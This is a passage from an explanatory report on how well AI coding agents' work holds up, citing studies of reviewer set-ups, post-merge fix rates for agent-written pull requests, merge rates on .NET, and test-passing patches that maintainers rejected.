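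Separate reviewers help to some extent. The review set-up that Qiu and Gill tested solved slightly more issues but used several times as many tokens. Sumner's reviewers saw only the patch, so the author couldn't persuade them with its reasoning. In one case, the new code scheduled a library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that was no longer reserved for it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. Nobody ran the translation without reviewers, so their overall contribution is unknown.

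A reviewer may also catch problems that no test covers, such as a design that will be hard to extend. Carlini gave some agents standing jobs of this sort, including merging duplicate code and criticising the overall structure. He still judged the code well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

### What happens to agents' work in real projects

Most real coding work is shorter than these projects, and records of it show how many faults get past the usual checks. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged into their code. They had data for the full 30 days after the merge for 4,505 of these. They counted a later pull request as a fix if it repaired the specific change and edited at least one of the same files. By this measure, 4.5% of the agents' pull requests needed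 a fix within 30 days.

Over a shared period, agents' work needed fixing more often than people's (3.68% versus 2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

These rates are low, but they are minimums because they exclude faults in files that the original change never touched, like the one that affected the expense tracker's export button. The data also end in July 2025, so they describe much older agents. Agents' work often gets little scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

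The same agent that made the original change wrote 69.6% of the fixes, which supports the view that errors don't have to persist, although someone or something had to notice each fault first.

The best warning sign was the number of commits in the original pull request. Within one project, and with the number of files held constant, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Hard tasks probably cause both the extra commits and the later faults, but a harness could still ask for human review when the number of commits is high.

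Many of the changes that agents propose are not merged. Microsoft reports that a GitHub coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main code of .NET, its programming platform, over ten months. The team merged 535 of them, or 61%. The other 39% isn't a failure rate, because some of those pull requests may have been unnecessary or still open.

A merged change may not work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

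*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the agent patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor quality or a failure to follow the project's conventions. If tests had been the only check, as they often are in an unattended run, the harness would have kept all of those patches and the agent would have built on them.
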